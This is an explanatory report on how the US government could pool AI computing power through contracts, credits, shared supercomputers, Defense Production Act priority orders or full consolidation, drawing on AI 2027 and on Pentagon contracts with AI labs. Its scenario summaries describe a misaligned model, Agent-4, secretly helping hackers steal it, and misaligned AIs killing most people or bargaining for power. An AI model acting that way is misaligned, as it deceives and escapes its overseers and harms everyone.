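# Pooling AI Computing Power Through Government Contracts and National Laboratory Partnerships

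## Contracts, partnerships and mergers as ways to combine computing power

Compute is the processing power, mostly AI chips in data centers, that companies use to train and run AI models. Private companies own most of it in the United States, but the federal government can pay to use a finished model, accept donated machine time, share a supercomputer with a company, pay a company to hold capacity ready, or invoke emergency law to put its own orders first. It could also go much further and put several AI companies under one command.

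Some forecasts of very advanced AI expect something like a merger of companies' computing power. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which the White House draws up plans to take the data centers of trailing companies and give them to the leader. People disagree about how much of the benefit of such a merger the government could get while the companies stay separate. Advocates of full consolidation, which means putting the compute, models and staff of several AI companies under one command, argue that only a single project can devote enough chips and talent to one goal. Supporters of the Defense Department's contracts with several labs at once point to competition and to not depending on any one supplier. Supporters of the Energy Department's Genesis Mission expect the gains to come from linking machines, laboratories and scientific data. Others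 want the government to reserve or own computing capacity that it can use in a crisis. Every approach here short of full consolidation is partial pooling, in which a common user or purpose gets some of several owners' compute or models while the owners stay separate.

### Training, experiments and inference

An AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. A training run is the single computation that produces the weights by processing large amounts of data and adjusting the numbers a little at a time. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *AI 2027* puts the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and real training gets perhaps 30% of that. A company with 100,000 H100s would therefore need about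 eight days to repeat the GPT-4 run.

A trained model's weights take up little storage. The stolen model in *AI 2027* is a file of about three terabytes, and the theft takes less than two hours. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Running a trained model to answer questions or do work is called inference, and a popular product needs a great deal of it.

AI companies use a large share of their computing power for work other than final training runs. Before a company commits to a final run, its researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs for its released models. They estimated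 that final runs made up 23% of this kind of spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computation than of spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and the other half for inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry.

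Three invented companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each with 100,000 chips, illustrate how the arrangements differ. If each company divides its chips as OpenAI seems to have done, about 50,000 serve customers, 45,000 run experiments and 5,000 do final training runs. This split is only a rough guide because the OpenAI figures come from two different years. The 5,000 is a yearly average, since final training might use 20,000 chips for three months and none for the rest of the year.

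### Who owns the machines

Most AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the companies that own the most data center capacity and either use it themselves or rent it out. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The US government's own machines, many of them at the Energy Department's national laboratories, are a small part of the remaining 29%.

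The frontier labs, which train the most capable models, often rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Google owns its chips but divides them among its lab, Google DeepMind, and its other internal uses and outside cloud customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. SpaceX, which now contains the rival lab xAI, rents out some of its data center capacity to customers that include Anthropic and Google.

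One company can own a machine while another holds the model weights on it and decides what it runs. Anthropic, for example, can run its own model on a competitor's chips without giving the competitor the model. If two labs that rent computing power merged, they would combine their staff, weights and leases, but other companies would still own the buildings. The merger would also leave out many chips, since Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs.

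### A ladder of arrangements

Suppose an epidemic breaks out and the government wants an AI system to work through an enormous list of candidate drugs. The job takes 3 million chip-days, which could mean 300,000 chips for ten days or 30,000 chips for a hundred. Ash, Birch and Cedar have 300,000 chips between them, all busy with other work. The table lists six ways to do the job, ordered by how much control passes to the government. The chip numbers are made up, and a different contract would change them.

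| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | Who holds the weights | Who decides what runs | The drug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying access to a model | The company or its landlord | The company | The company; the government only sends requests | 6,000 chips, 500 days |
| Receiving credits | The company or its landlord | The company, unless users bring their own model | The users, until the credits run out | A quarter of the job |
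| Sharing a machine | The company, the government or both | Whoever supplies the model, unless the agreement differs | Both, by an agreed division of time | 10,000 chips, 300 days |
| Reserving capacity | The company or its landlord | The company, unless the government brings its own model | The government, on the reserved part | 30,000 chips, 100 days |
| Taking priority over other customers | The company or its landlord | The company | The government, for the orders it puts first | Up to 300,000 chips, 10 days |
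| Full consolidation | The merged project or the state, apart from leased machines | The merged project | One command | 300,000 chips, 10 days |

The government can buy access like any other business customer, sending requests over a network and getting answers back. Ash chooses which model to offer, sets the price and the rules of use, and may refuse some requests. If the three companies can spare 2% of their chips for government traffic, the search takes well over a year.

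Compute credits give free or discounted use of a company's machines or models, and are usually valued at the company's own prices. At $2 per chip-hour, within the $1.50 to $3.00 range that Denain and Wu assumed in their estimates, the whole drug search costs $144 million, so $36 million in credits pays for a quarter of it. This valuation can be misleading, because if Ash doubled its list price, the same machine time would count as a $72 million gift.

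In a shared machine, a company and a public body divide the time on one supercomputer, often at a national laboratory. For example, Birch and a laboratory might build a new one with 20,000 chips, with the laboratory getting half the time. A broader version links many machines. The Department of Energy says the Genesis Mission's planned platform will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. Connecting machines this way lets scientists reach them through one system, but does not by itself combine them into one larger computer.

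Reserved capacity is compute that a contract sets aside for one customer, or lets that customer call on under stated conditions. In the example, each company reserves a tenth of its chips. The company can leave these chips idle until the government calls on them, which is expensive, or run work on them that it can interrupt, which is cheaper but makes the government wait while the company clears the machines.

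With priority, the government does not need to reserve computing power in advance. When it places an order, the company must fill that order before serving its other customers. In the extreme case, the drug search gets every chip that Ash, Birch and Cedar have and finishes in ten days, if the work divides cleanly among three separate sets of machines.

Full consolidation also takes ten days. For this job, it supplies no more chips than an extreme use of priority would. But the merged project can copy Ash's model onto Birch's machines, move Cedar's researchers to another problem, and keep all the chips on government work after the epidemic ends. If Cedar rents its chips from a hyperscaler, the project inherits the lease and must either reach an agreement with the hyperscaler or get an order that binds it.

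### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, the main American law on priority, lets the president put government orders first and allocate materials and services for national defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) recounts that Congress passed it in 1950 for the Korean War and that later administrations have used it for purposes as different as missile production and deliveries of baby formula. Under *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules, an official gives an order one of two ratings. A "DO" order takes priority over ordinary business, and a "DX" order takes priority over both DO orders and ordinary business.

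The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* gives the president broad power to require any capable person to accept priority orders, and "to allocate materials, services, and facilities" as national defense requires. Congress added the word "services" in 1991, which could matter here because much computing power is rented. But the priority power excludes employment contracts, so the president could use it to make Ash run the drug search first, but not to draft Ash's engineers. The president also cannot control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without first finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption.

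The Act's original second title let the government requisition property and facilities, but that title ended in 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. The transfer of data centers in *AI 2027* would therefore have to rely on the surviving power to allocate facilities. That power lets the government direct how a building is used, which is a weaker basis for handing the building to a competitor than a power to seize it.

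Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, and as of August 2026 the expiry date was September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* described a House bill that would extend them by five years and attach new conditions to the priority power. In early December, the Interior Department issued procedures for priority orders in energy, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). Those procedures are poor evidence that the priority power still applies to compute, because a 1975 law keeps the president's energy power in force even if the rest of the Act lapses.

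### Four things that "pooling" can mean

People often use "pooling compute" to mean one larger training run. Ash, Birch and Cedar would train a single set of weights on their pooled chips, producing a model that none of them could train alone in the same time. The chips would have to keep combining their results, so the connections between sites matter as well as the number of chips. In the sketch above, the three companies use only 15,000 of their 300,000 chips for final runs in an average month. To use all 300,000 for one run, they would have to shut down their products and experiments until it finished.

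Increasing total research compute is a different aim, and for many purposes a more useful one. The three companies use about 135,000 chips for experiments, and most of these experiments can run on separate machines with no fast link between them. In *AI 2027*, the leading company uses 6% of its compute by the middle of 2027 to run 250,000 copies of its AI researcher and 25% for experiments. Its progress is limited by the compute available for experiments. Pooling research compute would mean running the most promising experiments on whichever machines are free. Someone would have to choose those experiments, and people at all three companies would need to receive the results.

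Companies can share models and know-how while transferring hardly any hardware. If Ash has the best model, it can copy the weights to Birch and Cedar so that all three fleets can run it on the drug search. Know-how is even easier to share, because a researcher can explain many useful training methods in conversation. It may also be worth more than the chips. If nine tenths of research spending goes to finding out what works, a company that is told what works can skip much of the search. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns from the frontier could in principle replicate its results for a fraction of the original cost, though their own data are only suggestive. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company that learns from others, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. The potential savings for competitors also give Ash a reason to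 refuse to share what it knows.

Pooling can also mean putting one person or body in charge of what the machines work on, who may use the models and when to stop. The government could do this without merging anything, by giving one official the power to direct three separate companies. In *AI 2027*, the White House expands a contract to create an "Oversight Committee" on which government employees serve alongside the leading company's managers. Companies can also share compute without any such authority, as SpaceX does by renting chips to Anthropic while the two continue to compete.

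## The case for a single consolidated project

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Supporters of such a project often expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to follow soon after, and they think the first country to control it will have an enormous military advantage. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) says the Defense Production Act might provide the legal power for such a project.

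### Aschenbrenner's joint venture

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, because Washington would not leave superintelligence to a startup. He calls it "The Project" and compares it to the building of the atomic bomb, but he does not think the government has to own the labs. He suggests that its relationship with them could resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud companies, AI labs and the government might form a joint venture, through defense contracts or some other means, and the labs would join more or less voluntarily.

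In practice this is much closer to full consolidation, although it resembles partial pooling on paper because private shareholders would still own the companies. Aschenbrenner expects the core research team, a few hundred people, to move to a secure site and work under a government chain of command. By contrast, when Boeing wins an ordinary defense contract, Lockheed's engineers stay at Lockheed and keep working on their own designs.

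### The transfer of compute in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the government reaches consolidation gradually. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose domestic competitors are three to nine months behind, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In late 2026 the Defense Department starts buying more help from OpenBrain with cyber operations, data analysis and research. According to the footnotes, it uses an other transaction agreement, a federal agreement exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, and gives the work a DX rating. Officials raise nationalization in February 2027, but the president's advisers talk him out of it.

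In the scenario, AI systems are doing most of OpenBrain's research by August 2027, and the White House prepares a plan to use the Defense Production Act if America's lead is in danger. The plan would give trailing companies' data centers to OpenBrain, changing the shares of the world's AI compute as follows. The figures for other American companies and the rest of the world are the remainders after subtracting the scenario's other numbers.

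| Owner or user | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 50% |
| Other American companies | 50% | 20% |
| China | 10% | 10% |
| Rest of the world | 20% | 20% |

OpenBrain does not get all of the American 70%. The remaining 20% is in small clusters, is doing critical work for someone else, or would be too hard to collect and secure.

Safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4, OpenBrain's best model, is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. A committee of managers and officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings depending on the decision. In the *AI 2027* race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain stays ahead of China with the compute it already has, so the government never carries out the transfer. In this ending, the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030.

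In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain soon shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can check, but it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, against 70-fold for Agent-4. With DeepCent catching up, the president uses the Act in November 2027 to close the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which now has five times as much as China. By February 2028 OpenBrain is slowly pulling ahead again, with a model that speeds up research 200-fold against DeepCent's 150-fold.

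In this story, the government takes the other companies' chips to make up for the lead OpenBrain gave up for a safety measure, building a model that people could understand. The transfer also depends on the companies' consent. The heads of the five companies do not sue, accept token payments for their compute, and get places in the merged project for themselves and much of their staff. If they resisted, according to a footnote, the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". A company might well resist in reality, as the administration's 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic suggests.

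*AI 2027* is a forecast, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues state that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation. The forecast's numbers illustrate the argument for consolidation but are not evidence that consolidation would work.

### Returns to scale in AI research

The argument starts with the claim that a large AI project gets more from each added chip than several small ones do. This claim was less plausible when people did all the research, because a small team with better ideas could beat a larger one with more hardware. Once AI systems do the research, a company with more chips can run more researchers as well as more experiments.

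In the scenario, compute for experiments then becomes the main limit on progress. In March 2027, OpenBrain's AI workforce equals 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. By September, it has 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Its algorithms then improve about 50 times as fast as they would without AI, which is a modest gain for that much labor.

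The transfer multiplies OpenBrain's compute by 2.5. Since the world's compute doubles about once a year in the scenario, this is worth roughly 16 months of ordinary growth. The effect on research speed is harder to estimate. If speed is proportional to C^α, where C is compute and α measures how strongly research responds to it, the merged project works 2.5 times as fast when α is 1 and about 1.6 times as fast when α is 0.5. The scenario's evidence about α is mixed. In August 2027, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and moves at half its pace, which fits a value near 1. Six months later, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, but its model speeds up research by only a third more than DeepCent's, though OpenBrain has also accepted a less efficient design for safety.

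Another problem is that the leading company gains much more than the country does. Ash, Birch and Cedar, the three invented companies from the previous section, each use about 45,000 chips for experiments. If Ash takes over the other two, its research compute triples to 135,000 chips. But Birch and Cedar were already doing research with their chips. If 40% of each company's experiments repeat work that the other two are also doing, the three companies produce 99,000 chips' worth of distinct experiments before the merger (27,000 each, plus the 18,000 that all three duplicate). With no duplication, the merged company produces 135,000, a 36% gain for the country.

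The companies could get the same 36% by sharing their results and dividing up the work. Returns to scale are therefore a reason to increase total research compute and share know-how, but rarely a reason to do one larger training run. In June 2027 OpenBrain decides against new giant runs and keeps training its existing model, although a later design occupies much of its hardware for about three weeks. A single larger run would also depend on whether distant data centers can work as one machine, which has technical limits.

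In the scenario, China's companies pool their resources in stages. They first exchange ideas while finishing their existing work. By the end of 2026, they also share model weights and split tasks among their data centers, with one campus training a new model, another handling artificial training data, and another running experiments.

### Using a lead to slow down

Advocates of consolidation also argue that a country needs a comfortable lead to be careful. When the committee in *AI 2027* debates Agent-4, the main reason for continuing is that DeepCent is only two months behind. Writing about real companies, Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at a dangerous moment, but a lead of a few months might not.

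Pooling compute could help a leading project catch up after pausing for safety work. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and stops for three months to fix a safety problem. If it then works at the same speed as its rival, it stays one month behind. If a merger lets it work 1.6 times as fast, it gains 0.6 months of progress every month and draws level in about seven weeks.

Using a lead for safety work requires common direction as well as more research compute and shared know-how, because someone must decide to give up the lead for safety. Merging projects does not guarantee that choice. In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps going even though it is ahead. A project that a government set up to beat China may also find it hard to stop while it is winning.

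### Guarding one project

Of the arguments for a single project, security depends least on forecasts of superintelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States might secure and organize such an effort, concludes that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. It also treats sabotage as a danger. Many data center components come from China and have long waiting times, which adds to that danger. A fairly cheap attack on the right equipment could disable a site for months, and China could then delay the replacement parts.

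A private company has reasons to protect its models less than the country would like. Strict security is expensive and slows researchers down, and a competitor that skips it can get ahead. The government can screen staff, use intelligence about foreign spies and demand protected supply chains. A single project also has fewer places to guard. If five labs each had an independent 10% chance of losing their best model to a spy in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project that was no easier to rob than each of the five would keep the risk at 10%, though foreign spies would presumably concentrate on it.

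Most of these protections need common control over who may see what, but not a single owner. In *AI 2027*, the government uses its contract to require security clearances at OpenBrain and applies some of the same measures to other companies. The measures only partly work. China has already stolen one model, and a spy continues to pass research secrets to Beijing until the government starts wiretapping employees. Such secrets spread easily because some of OpenBrain's staff live with people from other AI companies.

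But security does strengthen the case for a full merger in one respect. Partial pooling works best when companies share what they know, but every company that holds a secret is another place to steal it from. If Ash gives its model weights to Birch and Cedar, a spy can steal them from whichever of the three has the weakest security. A merged project on a guarded site could let all its researchers work together without that risk.

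### Racing between companies

Supporters also expect a merger to stop American companies from racing each other. A lab that delays a model for more testing may lose customers, investors and staff to a competitor that releases without waiting. Under a single command, no domestic competitor could take advantage of the delay. The companies would need only common direction for this, and would not have to combine their chips or share their models.

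*AI 2027* gives this part of the case little support, because its most important race is with China. A merger may make that race worse. After the transfer in the slowdown ending, China increasingly fears that America will build an insurmountable lead. China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if it cannot get a slowdown.

### Concentration of power and other objections

The most serious objection is that a merged project could give a few people control of the country, or of much more. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that a group of under 25 people gains control of the future, assuming that superintelligence comes this century and that AI systems faithfully carry out their controllers' wishes. Nonplus acknowledges that the figure rests largely on gut estimates, but the reasoning behind its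 parts is useful. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. One of the two largest routes is a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Consolidation would deliberately create that partnership and remove the government as an independent check on the company.

Supporters reply that someone will hold this power in any case, and that elected officials bound by a constitution are a better choice than a chief executive. The merged project in *AI 2027* has a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The full committee must approve changes to the document that governs the AIs' behavior, and every member can read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the models. These safeguards make it harder for one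 member to plot against the others, but do much less to stop the whole committee from acting together against everyone outside it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which was released in July 2026 and shares several writers with *AI 2027*, describes the outcome predicted in the earlier work as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

A single project is also a single point of failure. If its main model turns out to be misaligned, or its managers choose a bad safety method, no independent American lab has a different model to fall back on. *AI 2027* depicts this danger in China, where hundreds of experts claim to have a safety method that barely reduces performance, the leadership orders DeepCent to adopt one of them, and no other Chinese project is trying another approach. A merged project could reduce this risk by keeping rival teams inside it, as the Manhattan Project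 did when it pursued several ways of making bomb material at once. In the scenario, OpenBrain brings in dozens and later hundreds of outside safety researchers during the slowdown, partly to reduce groupthink. But internal rivals would still depend on the same managers for chips, and those managers may shut down a team that keeps reporting bad news.

Another objection to consolidation is the loss of competition. The president's advisers in *AI 2027* warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* argues from history that electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet are all essential to military power, yet the government is only a customer for them, and often not the largest one. On this view, the government can keep its secrets and its technological lead without the drawbacks of large-scale nationalization.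 Supporters of consolidation can answer that a six-month lead might be decisive if AI is improving itself, whereas nobody could win a war by being six months ahead in steel. That answer depends on the forecast of very fast progress. If progress is slower, competition has more time to produce benefits and a temporary lead is worth less.

### If several labs are close together

*AI 2027* makes consolidation look simple by giving the United States one obvious leader, OpenBrain. In January 2026 the research group behind it, the AI Futures Project, posted a scenario by Steven Veld in which two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain. The two competitors merge voluntarily in October 2027, partly because they distrust OpenBrain's safety practices. The government then has OpenBrain's Agent-4 and Elaris's best model test each other for misalignment. The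 results are hard for people to interpret, but the president orders Agent-4's shutdown. As further tests make the Elaris model look more trustworthy, he uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris.

The compute therefore moves from the former leader to a competitor. If the government had merged the other companies into OpenBrain a few months earlier, it would have given the country's chips to the misaligned model and lost the company that had a better one. A government that waits can compare several models before choosing. But waiting also has severe consequences in this story. Agent-4 secretly helps Chinese hackers steal it, and the misaligned AIs eventually bargain for rights to three quarters of space beyond Earth.

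AI Futures Project's recommendations have since moved away from a secret national project. *AI 2040* proposes an international deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The deal would spread know-how more widely than a merger would, without putting the companies' compute under one command. The security argument for consolidation is much weaker under this plan, because there is no reason to steal public research. But the plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to it and verifying each other's compliance.

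There may be little time for either approach. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and its authors raised this to about 75% in July. Then METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI system that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that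 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

A shorter timeline makes existing chips more valuable, since new data centers may come too late. It also leaves less time to negotiate a merger, fight lawsuits, move staff and secure the sites, all of which would disrupt research at first. In response to their forecast, Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement, rather than a merger. They argue that companies are not on track to align such a system and that China could probably steal the method for training it. The companies could keep their chips, models and staff during a pause, but all of them would have to accept the same decision about when to stop.

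## Defense Department contracts and the case for buying from several labs

The Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, buys from several AI companies at once. In June and July 2025 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. In 2026 it cut off Anthropic after a dispute over limits on military use, and signed agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks. All the companies kept their own chips, staff and research plans.

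### Use without ownership

Supporters of this approach argue that the department wants AI for tasks such as summarizing intelligence reports or planning a supply route, which take a trained model and enough chips to run it. The department can get both without owning the lab, and it avoids most of the cost of development, which the lab can spread over all its customers. When the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced the July awards, it called its strategy "commercial-first" and presented commercial products as the faster way to get AI into use.

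Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has argued for having more than one supplier. In an interview reported in the DefenseScoop article *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), he called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". If that model had fallen behind, he argued, troops would have been stuck with an inferior tool in an industry whose leader can change every month. The same reasoning counts against an early merger, since a customer with several labs to choose from can switch when another pulls ahead.

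Models also have different strengths. Michael said that military users of Maven, a targeting and intelligence system run by the software company Palantir, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He gave no test results, and he had a reason to praise Anthropic's replacements because the company was suing his department. Still, a fast model may be better for sorting thousands of messages, and a slower one for a difficult analysis.

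Having several suppliers also protects the department if one leaves. Google once worked on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts that more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and Google did not seek a follow-on contract. The department nevertheless came to depend on one company again. According to Scientific American, Anthropic's Claude was until recently the only large language model publicly known to be running on its classified networks.

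Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of becoming unusable in a given year because it quits, falls behind or suffers a serious breach. If the department buys from three suppliers and their failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But the suppliers may depend on the same cloud company or kind of chip. If there is also a 2% chance of an event that stops all three, the chance of losing them all rises to about 2.1%, and adding a fourth supplier with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

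A backup supplier also helps little until its model is installed and staff know how to use it. On September 10, 2026, about six months after the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products, Michael said that roughly 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies. Maven had switched months earlier. This shows that the department can replace a frontier lab, but six months is a long time to switch in an emergency.

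Access to rival models can partly make up for weak legal rights over any one of them. The department has long had trouble with "vendor lock", in which only the original maker can maintain or improve a system. Trope cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, on the Army's and Air Force's lack of technical data rights for equipment including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft. In August 2025 the department published a guide to negotiating such rights for AI systems, so that it could modify and upgrade them with or without the original contractor. A frontier lab is unlikely to hand over everything needed to retrain its best model. But if the department builds its software to work with different models, it can replace a model instead of altering it.

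### How a prototype agreement works

The 2025 awards were prototype other transaction agreements, which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a flexible but legally binding way to fund research and prototypes. Section 4022 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code authorizes them. The department usually has to show either that a "nontraditional" contractor is playing a significant part or that private parties are paying at least a third of the cost. A nontraditional contractor is roughly a company without recent defense work under the government's full accounting standards. OpenAI's award met the first condition, according to HigherGov's copy of the federal record, *HQ08832590012*.

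Other transaction agreements are free from the ordinary rules, so they are quicker to write and easier for a software company to accept, but the government loses some protections. Trope explains that the standard disputes clause in ordinary defense contracts requires a contractor to keep working while the two sides argue over a claim. That clause does not automatically apply to an other transaction agreement, so the department would have to negotiate for something similar. The public also sees less of these agreements because they do not appear on USASpending.gov, the main public website for federal spending, according to Poulson in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*.

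A successful prototype can lead to a much larger purchase. Section 4022 lets the department give the same company a follow-on production award without a new competition if it chose the company competitively and the company successfully completed the prototype. If OpenAI builds a good tool for sorting intelligence reports under such an agreement, the department can buy it for the whole military without asking Google to bid. This saves time but weakens the argument from competition, because companies that missed the prototype stage cannot bid for the larger purchase.

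OpenAI received its award on June 16, 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI received theirs on July 14. The government could spend up to $200 million under each agreement, but the department legally committed far less at the start. The award notices for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each give an initial commitment of $1,999,998, about 1% of the maximum. Anthropic's notice is in HigherGov's records, and Google's appears in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* lists the same sum for AIQ Phase, apparently the company through which xAI made its agreement.

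Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years. OpenAI's was due to end in June 2026, but an amendment extended it to June 2027. At the end of March 2026, the contract's record listed only about $2 million committed, and its recorded value had risen by one dollar since the award. The department may be paying OpenAI through other channels. Poulson found a separate $3.5 million contract for training U.S. Cyber Command staff to use AI platforms, more than the amount committed under OpenAI's "$200 million" deal.

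At $2 per chip-hour, the drug search described earlier would cost $144 million. An agreement that reached its ceiling would cover that with $56 million left over. The $2 million that the department committed to OpenAI would pay for 1.4% of the search. Some of the money must also pay for engineers, security work and software.

### What each side supplies

In September 2026, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents that it had obtained by suing the government, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and to give the department access to their best language models.

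The four companies also agreed to advise the department. They brief officials on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on the department's plans for using AI, and teach seminars. Their engineers and policy experts take part in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a simulated crisis. The companies also provide "risk forecasting", predictions of the dangers their next models might create. Google also briefs the department on how America's adversaries use AI.

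In return, the department can give the companies briefings on military missions and threats, its plans for adopting AI, and benchmark datasets, which are test problems for measuring a model's performance. A dataset might contain a thousand old supply requests and the decisions experts now consider correct. A lab could test each new version of its model on these requests, find the model's mistakes and adjust its training. The contracts state that this exchange should allow "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Ordinary software customers seldom give a supplier this much information or have this much influence over the product.

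The risk forecasts are the weakest part of the exchange. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She wants independent assessments instead. Four forecasts help the department notice when one lab omits a danger that the others mention. They are much less useful for detecting a bias that all four labs share, and every lab benefits if the Pentagon believes that the lab's next model will be extremely powerful.

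There is no public evidence so far that the 2025 agreements pool any hardware. The Intercept's account mentions no clause that sets computing power aside for the department, gives it the model weights to keep, or requires the four companies to work with one another, though a good part of the text is secret and could contain one. As the project grew, new versions of the contracts added deliverables, and the government redacted their descriptions. It also withheld the whole "System Oversight" section of a February 2026 OpenAI amendment. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' contracts covering classified networks.

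### The dispute over refusals

Companies train their models to refuse some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. These refusals are especially important on a classified network, where a company may have no other control over how people use its model. In a court filing reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic stated that it cannot see what its models are doing or shut them down once the Pentagon deploys them. It can still use training to influence how the models behave and the contract to influence how the government uses them.

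The released documents include an updated OpenAI agreement, labeled P00003, under which the company would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that a separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

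An OpenAI spokesperson said that the document was apparently an early draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. The department then stated that the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

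Everyone's account is consistent with the department having asked for a model that seldom refuses. It is still unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted, because neither side has released the contract they call final. OpenAI's February 27 amendment, which covers classified networks, has the same heading about refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted all the text beneath it. The denials cover only one phrase, so the redacted text could still ask for something similar in different words.

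OpenAI has also described limits on what the department can demand. According to Fortune (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in February that the government would let the company build its own layers of safety controls and would not force it to make a model do a task the model refuses. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept reads the wording as ultimately permitting any use the government considers legal.

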